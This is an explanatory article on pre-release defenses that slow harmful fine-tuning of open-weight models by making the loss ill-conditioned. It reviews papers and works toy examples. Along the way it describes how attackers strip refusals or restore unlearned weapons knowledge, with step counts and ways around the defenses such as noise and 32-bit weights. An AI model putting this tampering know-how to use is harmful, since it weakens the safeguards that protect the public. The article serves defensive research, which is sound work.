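# Slowing harmful fine-tuning by changing the curvature of the loss

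## Why the curvature of the loss limits the speed of fine-tuning

Harmful fine-tuning is the further training of a released AI model on data meant to produce harmful behavior or restore knowledge that the developer removed. It is mainly a problem for open-weight models, which are language models and image generators whose developers publish the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what the model computes. Anyone who has the weights can continue training the model. One family of defenses tries to slow this training. Before publishing the model, the developer alters it so that each step of gradient descent, the algorithm behind practically all such training, makes little progress on harmful data. These defenses use optimization theory that long predates language models and relates the speed of gradient descent to the curvature of the function being minimized.

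### The release setting

A developer may train a model to refuse harmful requests, or remove dangerous knowledge from it, before publishing the weights. An attacker can then download a complete copy and fine-tune it with whatever data, training algorithm, settings (hyperparameters) and number of steps he chooses. If a run goes badly, he can start again from the original file. The developer can't see any of this or patch the copy. In *TAMPERBENCH*, a toolkit for attacking open-weight language models, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) sort defenses by when they act: before release, during fine-tuning, or afterwards. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can act at any of these stages, but a developer who has published the weights can act only before release.

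In their attack procedure, they run 40 trials with different hyperparameters for each pairing of a model with an attack. They keep the most harmful outcome, provided the model has lost no more than 10 percent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, some of the attacks counted as successful would leave a model that agrees to everything but can no longer help with much. An attacker who fails at one setting will try another, so testing a defense at a single setting shows very little about how well it works.

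In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a defender who intervenes once, at step 0, to maximize the number of training steps that the attacker needs. They leave out attackers with the budget to train a model from scratch or to distill one, that is, to train a new model on the old one's outputs. They also distinguish accidental misuse, which the defense only has to make less likely, from deliberate attempts to get around the defense by motivated people with some skill and money. A slowdown could be well worth having against accidental misuse and still fail against deliberate attacks.

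### Loss, steps and learning rate

Training means lowering the loss, a single number that measures how badly a model does on a set of examples. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 1/10, the loss is ln 10, about 2.3. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so an average loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, the same as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity on ordinary text is a quick check that a model still works. Rosati and colleagues say a training run has diverged, meaning that it has broken the model, once perplexity has doubled, a rise of about 0.69 in the average loss.

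The harmful loss is the same quantity measured on harmful data. The attacker wants it low and the defender wants it to stay high.

To lower a loss $f$, gradient descent computes the gradient $\nabla f$, a list with one entry per weight that gives the slope of the loss in that weight. It then moves all the weights a little way downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla f(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the weights after $t$ steps, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. People mostly fine-tune language models with variants of this rule, such as Adam, which adjust the step for each weight separately, but plain gradient descent has the simplest theory.

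An attacker with limited hardware doesn't need to train every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix and trains only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1 percent as many. Hossain and colleagues name LoRA among the techniques that let attackers tamper with models using little compute.

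### How many steps an attack takes without a defense

This work often uses two test sets, BeaverTails and WMDP. BeaverTails contains questions with answers that human annotators labeled as safe or harmful, and an attacker can use the harmful ones as training data. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a multiple-choice exam on knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Researchers use its biology part, WMDP-Bio, to check whether a model has lost such knowledge and whether fine-tuning brings it back (relearning). Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent.

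Rosati and colleagues ran both attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion weights, before applying any defense of their own. They counted the steps until the model scored above 60 percent on the attacker's task. The BeaverTails attack took about 293 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and 40 steps at $3 \times 10^{-5}$. The relearning attack started from a copy of the model already treated with ELM, an unlearning method. This copy scored 20 percent on WMDP-Bio, no better than guessing. Relearning took about 120 steps at $10^{-6}$ and 26 to 33 steps at the four higher rates they tried.

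These numbers are small, and much of the difference between them comes from the learning rate. On BeaverTails, the higher learning rate cut the work by a factor of seven. The attacker would like to raise the rate further, but the curvature of the loss prevents this.

### Curvature and the Hessian

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current weights, and curvature is the rate at which that slope changes as the weights move. The loss has a curvature in every direction the weights could move, and the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, describes these curvatures. For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so nobody writes it out in full, and every practical method uses an estimate.

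What matters about the Hessian here is its singular values. Any matrix turns a sphere of unit vectors into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of that ellipsoid's half-axes: the largest says how much the matrix can stretch a vector, the smallest how little. For a Hessian they are the sizes of the curvatures along a set of mutually perpendicular directions. (Many papers speak of eigenvalues instead. For a Hessian these are the same numbers with a sign attached, negative where the loss curves downward.)

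The largest singular value is called the sharpness. The smoothness constant $L$ is an upper limit on how fast the gradient can change anywhere, so it is at least as large as the sharpness at any point. The condition number, $\kappa$, is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, and a matrix with a large condition number is called ill-conditioned. Some directions in a large network may have no curvature, which would make the ratio infinite, so in practice the smallest singular value usually means the smallest one above zero. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) bases a defense on the condition number.

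### A bowl with curvatures 100 and 1

Take a loss with only two weights:

$$f(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(100x^2 + y^2\right)$$

This is a long, narrow bowl with its bottom at (0, 0). The curvature is 100 along $x$ and 1 along $y$, so the sharpness and the condition number are both 100. The gradient is $(100x,\ y)$, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1 - 100\eta$ and $y$ by $1 - \eta$. The two coordinates change independently, but both have to use the same learning rate.

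The steep direction limits that rate. For $x$ to shrink, the factor $1 - 100\eta$ must lie between −1 and 1, so $\eta$ must stay below 2/100. At 0.021, just over the limit, every step multiplies $x$ by −1.1. The weight jumps from one wall of the bowl to the other, landing a bit higher each time, and after 100 steps it is nearly 14,000 times as far from the bottom as at the start.

With a learning rate of 1/100, the error in $x$ vanishes in one step. The error in $y$ shrinks by only 1 percent per step, so it takes $\ln 0.01 / \ln 0.99$, or about 458 steps, to fall to 1 percent of its initial size. A rate of 1 would eliminate the error in the shallow direction, $y$, in one step, but that rate is too large for the steep direction, $x$.

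The same calculation for other bowls, always with a curvature of 1 in the shallow direction and a learning rate of one over the sharpness:

| Steep curvature | Condition number | Learning rate | Error left in the shallow direction after one step | Steps until 1 percent is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1/10 | 90% | about 44 |
| 100 | 100 | 1/100 | 99% | about 458 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 99.99% | about 46,000 |

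For large condition numbers, the number of steps is close to 4.6 times $\kappa$. An attacker can reduce it by tuning the learning rate. In *Why Momentum Really Works*, Gabriel Goh derives the best constant rate for a bowl of this kind, which is 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest curvature. Here that rate is 2/101, which reduces the number of steps from 458 to about 230. Tuning the rate therefore at most halves the number, though other optimizers can reduce it further.

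Making the whole bowl 100 times steeper does not slow the attacker. With curvatures of 10,000 and 100, the attacker has to use a learning rate of 1/10,000, but the shallow direction is also 100 times steeper than before. The error in that direction therefore still shrinks by 1 percent per step, and the attacker again needs 458 steps. In exact arithmetic, the number of steps depends only on the ratio of the two curvatures.

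The loss initially falls much faster than the distance to the bottom. At (1, 1) the loss is 50.5, and after one step at rate 1/100 it is 0.49. Almost all of the loss was in the steep direction, so the remaining hundreds of steps only reduce the last 1 percent. Goh describes the same general pattern of rapid early progress followed by much slower progress. This is a concern for a defender, because the 458 steps protect something only if what the attacker wants depends on the shallow direction.

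### The textbook bound

The bowl is a special case of a standard theorem, which Sébastien Bubeck proves in his textbook *Convex Optimization* (2014). It needs two assumptions about the loss. The loss must be smooth, so that no curvature anywhere exceeds $L$. And it must be strongly convex, which means that no curvature anywhere falls below some positive number $\mu$. A loss that meets both conditions is bowl-shaped everywhere and has a single lowest point $\theta^*$. The condition number is then $\kappa = L/\mu$, and gradient descent with the constant learning rate $1/L$ satisfies

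$$\|\theta_t - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t} \|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2$$

The inequality means that the squared distance to the best weights shrinks by at least a fraction $1/\kappa$ per step. That fraction is 1 percent for a condition number of 100 and 0.01 percent for 10,000. Zheng and colleagues apply the inequality to fine-tuning, replacing $L$ and $\mu$ with singular values of the harmful loss's Hessian, and conclude that a larger condition number makes a model harder to fine-tune.

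The inequality bounds the squared distance, so reducing the distance to 1 percent of its starting value means reducing the square to one ten-thousandth. At 1 percent per step, the bound takes about 916 steps to fall that far, while training on the bowl took 458. The bound is correct, but its step count is too high by a factor of two even for a loss this simple. It is also only an upper limit on the remaining distance, so a bound that falls slowly does not prove that training is slow, as *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) stresses.

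### Where a real network departs from the bowl

The loss of a neural network is not strongly convex, because it has flat directions and directions that curve downward. Its curvature also changes as the weights move. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) showed how much these properties matter in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, which measured the sharpness of small networks throughout training.

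Cohen and colleagues found that a quadratic bowl behaves as expected. With curvatures of 20 and 1, the learning rate limit is 2/20, so a rate of 0.09 converges and one of 0.11 diverges. On networks, the sharpness (the largest curvature) kept rising during training. In one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. With ordinary learning rates, it rose until it reached $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Above that limit, training on a quadratic bowl diverges. In one run with a rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 and the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, more widely each time. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. The loss then continued to fall unevenly, while the sharpness hovered around the limit. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

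They worked with small networks, as nearly everyone who studied the question did for a long time, because measuring sharpness directly requires so much computation. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) introduced a measure that requires less. They take the direction of the next training step, search for the smallest learning rate at which that step would raise the loss, and divide 2 by that rate. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. They call the result critical sharpness, and they used it to observe the same steady rise in OLMo-2, a family of openly published language models, at up to 7 billion weights.

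The curvature at release is only a starting value, which the attacker's own training will change. A learning rate above the classical limit also does not always ruin a run, since the weights may bounce into a flatter region and continue training from there. But in the runs of Cohen and colleagues, the sharpness rose gradually to the limit on its own and then stayed close to it. A defender who multiplies the sharpness by several thousand before release creates a much larger mismatch with the learning rate, and whether a network recovers from that has to be tested.

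### What the defender wants

Zheng and colleagues use the word immunization for changing a model before release so that it is hard to fine-tune on harmful data, no harder to fine-tune on other data, and about as good as before at its original task. Rosati and colleagues allow fine-tuning to become slower on all data, including harmless data, but they more strictly require the altered model to give the same outputs as the original, up to a small tolerance. Under either definition, the defender tries to increase the number of steps that harmful training takes. In the bowl example, this means raising the condition number from 100 to 10,000, and so the number of steps from 458 to 46,000, while people who use the model without fine-tuning it notice no difference.

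## Deciding which property of the loss to change

How long an attack takes depends on whether the attacker gets stuck, how far the weights must move, and how large each step can be. Rosati and colleagues derive three options for the defender from this: trap the attacker in a bad minimum, increase the distance to the harmful solution, or increase the curvature of the loss. They reject the first two and base their defense on curvature.

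### Traps and distance

A bad minimum is a point where the harmful loss is still high but rises in every direction, so gradient descent stops there. Rosati and colleagues cite work in random matrix theory suggesting that such points are rare in deep networks and may not always exist. Where they exist, finding one is computationally intractable. An attacker can also escape one by adding random noise to the gradient steps.

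Rarity and intractability are claims about networks in general, so a defender who chooses the weights might still be able to build a trap on purpose. The noise is a harder problem for the defender, since using it takes the attacker almost no effort. Researchers have kept trying to build traps despite these objections. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) encoded a blocking mechanism in a network's starting weights to keep it performing badly on a harmful task even after training on that task. More recently, *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* returned to traps because protection based on the condition number may not last.

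The distance that fine-tuning has to cover is already short, because pretraining leaves a model close to good weights for many tasks. Rosati and colleagues add that gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on harmful data, has failed as a way to increase this distance. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), which deals with relearning after unlearning, argues that robustness depends on where the weights have moved. The change should fall on weights that the removed knowledge depends on and avoid those that the remaining abilities need. Moving the weights a long way can also break the model, which doesn't count as robustness.

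### Two step counts that depend on L

Rosati and colleagues support the choice of curvature with two textbook results. In both, $D = \|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|$ is the distance from the released weights $\theta_0$ to the weights $\theta_*$ that the attacker is trying to reach.

Plain gradient descent comes first. If the loss is smooth with constant $L$, one step at learning rate $1/L$ lowers it by at least $\|\nabla f\|^2 / 2L$. The loss cannot fall by more than the gap between its starting value and its minimum, so the gradient can't stay large for long. After $k$ steps, the smallest gradient so far satisfies

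$$\min_i \|\nabla f(\theta_i)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2L\,(f(\theta_0) - f(\theta_*))}{k} \;\le\; \frac{L^2 D^2}{k}$$

The second inequality holds because a smooth loss can rise by at most $\tfrac{L}{2}D^2$ over a distance $D$ from its minimum. To bring the gradient down to a size $\epsilon$, it therefore suffices to take

$$k = \frac{L^2 D^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps. The loss need not be convex, but the result is correspondingly weak. A small gradient is not what the attacker wants, and he may find one in a flat region where the harmful loss is still high.

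The other result concerns Nesterov's accelerated method, which carries part of each step over into the next and evaluates the gradient a little way ahead. For a smooth convex loss, it comes within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss after

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2LD^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

steps. No method that uses only gradients can improve on this rate for all such losses, which is why Rosati and colleagues treat it as the attacker's best case.

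If a defender multiplies $L$ by 10,000 and leaves everything else in the formulas alone, the count for gradient descent rises by a factor of 100 million and the count for Nesterov's method by a factor of 100. The figure for gradient descent is too high if the altered model gives the same outputs as before, because the gap $f(\theta_0) - f(\theta_*)$ is then unchanged and the middle expression above grows only in proportion to $L$, by a factor of 10,000.

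Like the bound based on the condition number, both counts have a more serious problem. Rosati and colleagues write them with a "≥" sign and call them lower bounds, but they prove that this many steps are enough, not that the attacker needs them. The difference can be large. For the bowl with curvatures 100 and 1 and a starting point of (1, 1), $L$ is 100 and $D^2$ is 2, so the formula gives 20,000 steps to bring the gradient down to size 1. A single step at rate 1/100 brings it to 0.99. For Nesterov's method, the formula gives 28 steps to push the loss below 0.5, but the method's first step, an ordinary gradient step, already brings the loss to 0.49.

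The optimality of Nesterov's rate means only that some loss with a given $L$ is that hard to minimize. This doesn't support the argument unless the defender also shows that his own harmful loss is equally hard to minimize.

### Raising L is not the same as raising the condition number

Papers on these defenses often treat a larger $L$ and a larger condition number as one aim. Four bowls show the difference.

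| Steep and shallow curvature | L | Condition number | Learning rate 1/L | Steps until 1 percent of the shallow error is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1 | 100 | 100 | 1/100 | about 458 |
| 10,000 and 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 1/10,000 | about 458 |
| 100 and 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 1/100 | about 46,000 |
| 10,000 and 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1/10,000 | about 46,000 |

Steepening the whole bowl raises $L$ but doesn't slow the attacker. Flattening only the shallow direction leaves $L$ and the learning rate unchanged, but the attacker needs a hundred times as many steps. Steepening only the steep direction raises both $L$ and the condition number, and it increases the number of steps by the same factor.

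The formulas with $L$ are consistent with the second row. They give larger counts for a bowl that is steeper everywhere only if the target $\epsilon$ stays fixed. Multiplying a loss by 100 also multiplies its gradients by 100, so an attacker who aims for the same relative improvement has a target 100 times as large. $L/\epsilon$ and both counts then stay the same.

Raising $L$ is still useful in practice because learning rates have a lower limit. According to Rosati and colleagues, many language models learn nothing below a rate of about $10^{-6}$. On a quadratic loss, a sharpness above 2 million would push every stable rate below that limit. The attacker would then have no rate that trains the model without breaking it.

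One likely cause of such a floor is rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. An attacker can lower this floor by keeping the weights in 32-bit format, where the gap after 1 is about 0.00000012, but that takes more memory and he still has to take all the small steps. Rounding helps the defender only where gradients stay small. If every curvature rises together, the gradients grow as the learning rate shrinks, so the updates stay the same size. So even this floor helps the defender only if some directions stay shallow while others become steep, which again means a larger condition number.

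### Where the harmful behavior has to lie

One step from (1, 1) removes about 99 percent of the loss in the original bowl. In a bowl with curvatures of 10,000 and 1, the condition number is 100 times higher, yet one step removes 99.99 percent of the loss. If the attacker starts at (0, 1) instead, all of the loss lies in the shallow direction, and one step at rate 1/100 on the original bowl removes only 2 percent.

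The defender does have a guarantee in the shallow direction, since even the best constant learning rate only about halves the 458 steps. But the guarantee only helps if the attacker needs to move in that direction. Nguyen and colleagues also prove lower bounds on the remaining loss, and theirs depend on the size of the gradients as well as the condition number.

Removing the harmful information from a model does not guarantee that an attacker can't recover it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives an example in which the model's internal representation is entirely independent of the labels the attacker wants, yet one training step recovers them. It concludes that a guarantee must constrain how the attack unfolds during training. The $L$-based counts do concern the course of training, but they give an upper bound on the number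 of steps an attack needs, and a defender needs a lower bound.

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, 2018) found that the gradient soon lies mostly within the few steepest directions of the Hessian, and suggested that learning may happen there. If so, a defense that works by leaving the other directions slow would be less effective.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports a more direct test on small image classifiers. After some ordinary training, the experimenters restricted each update to the steepest directions, and the training loss stopped falling. When they removed those directions instead, the loss fell just as it did in ordinary training. Apparently the gradient can point mostly along the steep directions while the useful progress happens in other directions, as when the weights bounce between the walls of a valley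 while moving slowly along its floor.

This is encouraging for the defender, but these were small networks learning a task from scratch. The attacks on undefended Llama-3.1-8B at the higher learning rates took only a few dozen steps, which could well fall within the early phase of rapid progress. Restoring removed knowledge may also differ from removing refusals, because knowledge involves many facts, whereas a refusal can depend on the first few words of an answer.

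### A sharp harmful loss and a sharp safety loss

Sharpness can help or hurt the defender, depending on which loss is sharp. The attacker is trying to minimize the harmful loss, so making it sharp limits his learning rate. But he doesn't mind raising the safety loss, which is measured on prompts the model should refuse. If the safety loss is sharp, small changes to the weights are enough to destroy the refusals. For example, if its curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, moving 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5 in the first direction and 0.005 in the second.

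Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that safety training produces this second kind of sharpness. They measure it with the Fisher information matrix, which averages products of the gradients of the model's log-probabilities. For a model that fits its safety data perfectly, as their theory assumes, this matrix equals the Hessian of the safety loss. They propose three conditions under which even harmless fine-tuning breaks a model's refusals:

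- The safety loss is steep in a few directions and nearly flat in the rest.
- The fine-tuning gradient at first points almost entirely away from the steep directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path toward them.

Under these conditions, the displacement along the steep directions after training time $t$ is at least about $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2$, where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the path bends. With a curvature of at least $\lambda$ in those directions, the safety loss rises by at least

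$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\,\lambda\gamma^2 t^4$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the minimum damage by 16. This law describes early training with very small steps. It would explain why refusals seem to hold for a while and then fail suddenly.

The experiments only partly support this picture. Springer and colleagues used 100 safe answers from BeaverTails and found that a few directions account for most of the Fisher matrix. They then fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, on seven datasets ranging from school mathematics to openly harmful answers, and had another model rate the responses to 520 harmful requests. After full fine-tuning, a score for how far the weights had moved along the steep safety directions mostly separated the damaging datasets from the harmless ones. The relationship was unclear with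 LoRA, which needs less computation and which many attackers would use. They did not measure the bending itself because that would take too much computation.

The results in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) complicate the claim that safety is sharp at release, because they show that a safety loss can be flat at release while safety is still easy to remove by fine-tuning. In the paper's measurements, safety training made the Fisher matrix for refusals roughly a hundred times smaller across most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then increased the sharpness of one matrix in the last layer by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for a general knowledge task. The share of harmful requests that the models answered rose from near zero to as much as 85.7 percent.

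Part of this pattern follows from the form of the loss. Take a harmful prompt with only two possible answers, a refusal with probability $p$ and a harmful answer with probability $1-p$, and let $z$ be the difference between the model's scores for them, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The safety loss is $-\ln p$ and the harmful loss is $-\ln(1-p)$. Both have curvature $p(1-p)$ with respect to $z$. At $z = 5$ the model refuses 99.3 percent of the time and the curvature is about 0.007. At $z = 0$ it refuses half the time and the curvature is 0.25, about 38 times as large. By this measure, the loss is nearly flat when the model refuses confidently and becomes sharper as its refusals weaken. The sharpening that Guo and colleagues observed may therefore be partly a result of the damage rather than its cause.

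A defender can't make the harmful loss sharp and the safety loss flat if the model chooses between two answers and its score $z$ is linear in the weights. The two losses then differ only by $z$, which has no curvature, so their curvatures are equal. In a real network the curvatures can differ, because the scores are not linear in the weights and a harmful answer continues for many words after the point where the model could have refused. The defender would have to use this difference to increase the curvature in directions the attacker does not need, while keeping it hard to train the model to produce harmful content or to stop refusing.

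A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can more easily keep a model within the region of weights where it still refuses harmful requests. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) mentions AsFT, which anchors the weights inside a narrow "safety basin" during training, but an attacker with his own copy of the model can fine-tune it without the anchor.

A 2025 position paper, *Foundational Models Must Be Designed To Yield Safer Loss Landscapes*, calls for developers to build in resistance during pretraining instead of adding it afterwards. It proposes combining loss-landscape engineering with self-destructing models and constrained optimization, while keeping useful fine-tuning possible. Guo and colleagues' account gives some support for starting this early, because it holds that models acquire their representations of harmful content in pretraining and that safety training mostly changes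 whether those representations lead to an answer or a refusal. Intervening in pretraining might give developers more control over which directions carry the harmful content. But they would have to decide what counts as harmful before the most expensive training run, and repeating that run to correct a mistake would cost far more than altering a finished model.

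## Training a model so that harmful data becomes ill-conditioned

Making every loss ill-conditioned slows honest users as much as attackers, so Zheng and colleagues look for a model whose loss is ill-conditioned only on harmful data. In the slides for their talk at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, they motivate this with a developer who erases unwanted pictures from an image generator before release and an attacker who fine-tunes it to produce Picasso images again. Their mathematics covers a much simpler attack, for which the bowl formulas are exact.

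### An attacker who trains only the last layer

Most neural networks consist of a feature extractor, which turns an input into a list of numbers called features, and a final linear layer, which turns the features into a prediction. In linear probing, the attacker freezes the extractor and trains only a new final layer. This needs little computing power and suits small datasets.

Zheng and colleagues assume an attacker who does this with gradient descent on the squared error. They also assume that the extractor is linear, so that it just multiplies the input by a square matrix $F$. If the rows of $X_H$ are the harmful inputs, $Y$ holds the answers the attacker wants and $w$ is the new final layer, the harmful loss is

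$$\|X_H F w - Y\|^2$$

and its Hessian with respect to $w$ is

$$H_H = F^\top K_H F, \qquad K_H = X_H^\top X_H$$

The Hessian for the harmful task is $H_H = F^\top K_H F$ (leaving out a factor of 2, which cancels in the condition number). $K_H$ is the covariance matrix of the harmful data, which describes how strongly each input varies and how the inputs vary together. The Hessian for the benign task, the harmless task on which the developer trains the model, is $H_P = F^\top K_P F$.

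The Hessian does not depend on the weights $w$, so the curvature stays the same throughout the attack, and the sharpness can't rise during training as it did in the networks that Cohen and colleagues studied. If no singular value of $H_H$ is zero, the loss is strongly convex and the textbook bound applies.

$Y$ doesn't appear in the Hessian either, so the defender needs examples of harmful inputs but not the answers to them. But this also means the defense can't distinguish between two tasks that use the same inputs. If a chemist trains a model to flag dangerous molecules and an attacker trains one to find them, both using the same list of molecules, training is equally slow for both.

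### Three conditions for an immunized model

Write $\kappa_H(F)$ and $\kappa_P(F)$ for the condition numbers of the two Hessians. With the identity matrix $I$ in place of $F$, the final layer works directly on the raw inputs. Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if it meets three conditions:

- $\kappa_H(F)$ is much larger than $\kappa_H(I)$, so the features make harmful training harder.
- $\kappa_P(F)$ is no larger than $\kappa_P(I)$, so the features don't make benign training harder.
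- The lowest loss on the benign task is about the same as it would be without immunization.

The definition sets no threshold for "much larger." In the linear setting, the last condition can always be met if $F$ is invertible, because the final layer can undo $F$. The weights $F^{-1}w$ on the features give the same predictions as $w$ on the raw inputs.

The attacker benefits from this too, because he can still reach the same lowest harmful loss as before, only more slowly. He can also skip $F$ and train on the raw inputs, which returns the condition number to $\kappa_H(I)$. Immunizing a linear model therefore gives no protection against an attacker who notices this. The linear case is useful as a theory of what might happen in deep networks, where raw pixels are a poor substitute for good features.

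### When the two tasks can be separated

In an example with two inputs, the benign covariance is diag(1, 4), a matrix with 1 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the harmful covariance is diag(4, 1). The features $F$ = diag(2, 1) double the first input. Since $F$ appears twice in the Hessian, this multiplies the curvature along the first input by 4.

| Task | Curvatures on raw inputs | Condition number | Curvatures with the features | Condition number |
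|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1 and 4 | 4 | 4 and 4 | 1 |
| Harmful | 4 and 1 | 4 | 16 and 1 | 16 |

At a learning rate of one over the sharpness, both tasks originally need about 16 steps to reduce the error in the shallow direction to 1 percent. With the features, the benign task needs one step and the harmful task needs about 71.

This works because the benign data vary least where the harmful data vary most. For any direction of the inputs, let $r$ be the variation of the harmful data along it divided by that of the benign data. Whatever $F$ is, the harmful curvature in each direction equals the benign curvature times the value of $r$ there. The largest harmful curvature is therefore at most $r_{\max}$ times the largest benign one, and the smallest at least $r_{\min}$ times the smallest benign one, so

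$$\kappa_H(F) \;\le\; \frac{r_{\max}}{r_{\min}}\,\kappa_P(F)$$

In the example, $r$ is 4 along the first input and 1/4 along the second, so the two condition numbers can differ by a factor of at most 16. The features diag(2, 1) achieve this. If the two covariances are equal, $r$ is 1 in every direction and the two condition numbers are the same for any features $F$. A defender can compute the limit on this factor from the data before training.

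Zheng and colleagues explain the matter through angles. They give a formula for the singular values of the Hessian,

$$\sigma_i = f_i^2 \sum_j \gamma_j\,(u_i^\top q_j)^2$$

where $f_i$ and $u_i$ are the singular values and left singular vectors of $F$, and $\gamma_j$ and $q_j$ are those of the covariance. The products $u_i^\top q_j$ measure how well the directions line up. From this they conclude that immunization depends on the angle between the singular vectors of the two covariances. If these vectors, sorted by size, line up perfectly, they argue that no features can maximize the harmful condition number and minimize the benign one at the same time.

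This conclusion is too strong. Suppose the benign covariance is diag(100, 1) and the harmful one is diag(4, 1), so that the two line up perfectly. The features diag(1/10, 1) still meet the definition, because they lower the benign condition number from 100 to 1 and raise the harmful one from 4 to 25. The formula is also exact only when the $u_i$ are singular vectors of the covariance, as they are in these examples. For a covariance with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the features diag(2, 1), the formula gives singular values of 8 and 2, and so a condition number of 4. The true singular values are about 8.6 and 1.4, which give a condition number of about 6.2. This doesn't affect the training algorithm, which computes the Hessian directly.

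### Two penalties on the singular values

To find such an $F$ for real data, Zheng and colleagues train it with a loss made of three terms, each with its own weight: the ordinary loss on the benign task, a penalty $R_{\text{well}}$ on the benign Hessian and a penalty $R_{\text{ill}}$ on the harmful one. For a matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$, none of them zero, the penalties are

$$R_{\text{well}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_{\max}^2 - \overline{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad R_{\text{ill}} = \frac{2}{\overline{\sigma^2} - \sigma_{\min}^2}$$

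where $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average of the squared singular values. $R_{\text{well}}$ comes from work by Nenov and colleagues (2024) on keeping neural networks numerically stable. It is zero when all singular values are equal, that is, when the condition number is 1. $R_{\text{ill}}$ is the new counterpart, and it becomes small when the smallest singular value lies far below the rest.

In the example, the features reduce $R_{\text{well}}$ on the benign Hessian from 3.75 to 0, and $R_{\text{ill}}$ on the harmful Hessian from 0.267 to 0.0157. (Both use the squares of the curvatures: for 4 and 1, the average square is 8.5.)

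Both penalties also depend on the overall scale of the matrix, unlike the condition number. Multiplying the harmful Hessian by 4 changes its singular values from 4 and 1 to 16 and 4. $R_{\text{ill}}$ then falls to 0.0167, nearly as low as with the good features, although the condition number is still 4. Zheng and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{1}{\ln\kappa} \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}^2\,R_{\text{ill}}$$

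so a small penalty guarantees a large condition number only if the largest singular value stays moderate. A defender who uses this penalty should track the condition number itself during training.

### The inverse covariance in the update

If the defender could change the Hessian directly, a gradient step on either penalty would be easy to analyze, because the gradient would have the same singular vectors as the Hessian and the step would rescale each singular value separately. But the defender can change only $F$, and the gradient with respect to $F$ has the form $K F M$, where $M$ has the same singular vectors as the Hessian. The covariance $K$ generally mixes the singular directions, so a step meant to shrink the smallest singular value also changes the others.

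Zheng and colleagues remove it by multiplying the gradient by $K^{-1}$. With a step size $\eta$ (the defender's own, not the attacker's learning rate), the update and its effect on the Hessian $H$ are

$$F' = F(I - \eta M), \qquad H' = (I - \eta M)\,H\,(I - \eta M)$$

and each singular value again changes by its own factor. For the harmful Hessian diag(4, 1) and $F = I$, a step on $R_{\text{ill}}$ of moderate size gives $F'$ = diag(1.2, 0.95). The singular values become 5.76 and 0.90, and the condition number rises from 4 to about 6.4.

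In code, the correction is a dummy layer that passes its input on unchanged and multiplies the gradient by $K^{-1}$ on the way back, so each update still needs only one backward pass. The implementation adds a small multiple of the identity to $K$ before inverting it, because $K$ may not have an inverse. This happens with images of digits, for example, if some pixels at the border are blank in every image.

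With the correction in place, Zheng and colleagues state a monotonicity theorem. A small enough step on $R_{\text{well}}$ alone lowers the benign condition number if the largest singular value is unique. A small enough step on $R_{\text{ill}}$ alone raises the harmful condition number if the smallest singular value is unique.

The stated range of step sizes for $R_{\text{well}}$ is too wide. For a benign Hessian of diag(4, 1), it allows any step size below 0.5, and the update multiplies the two singular values by $(1-4\eta)^2$ and $(1+\eta)^2$. A step size of 1/9 makes the singular values equal, which is ideal. A step size of 0.24 is also allowed, but it shrinks the larger value to 0.0064 and increases the other to 1.54, so the condition number rises from 4 to 240.

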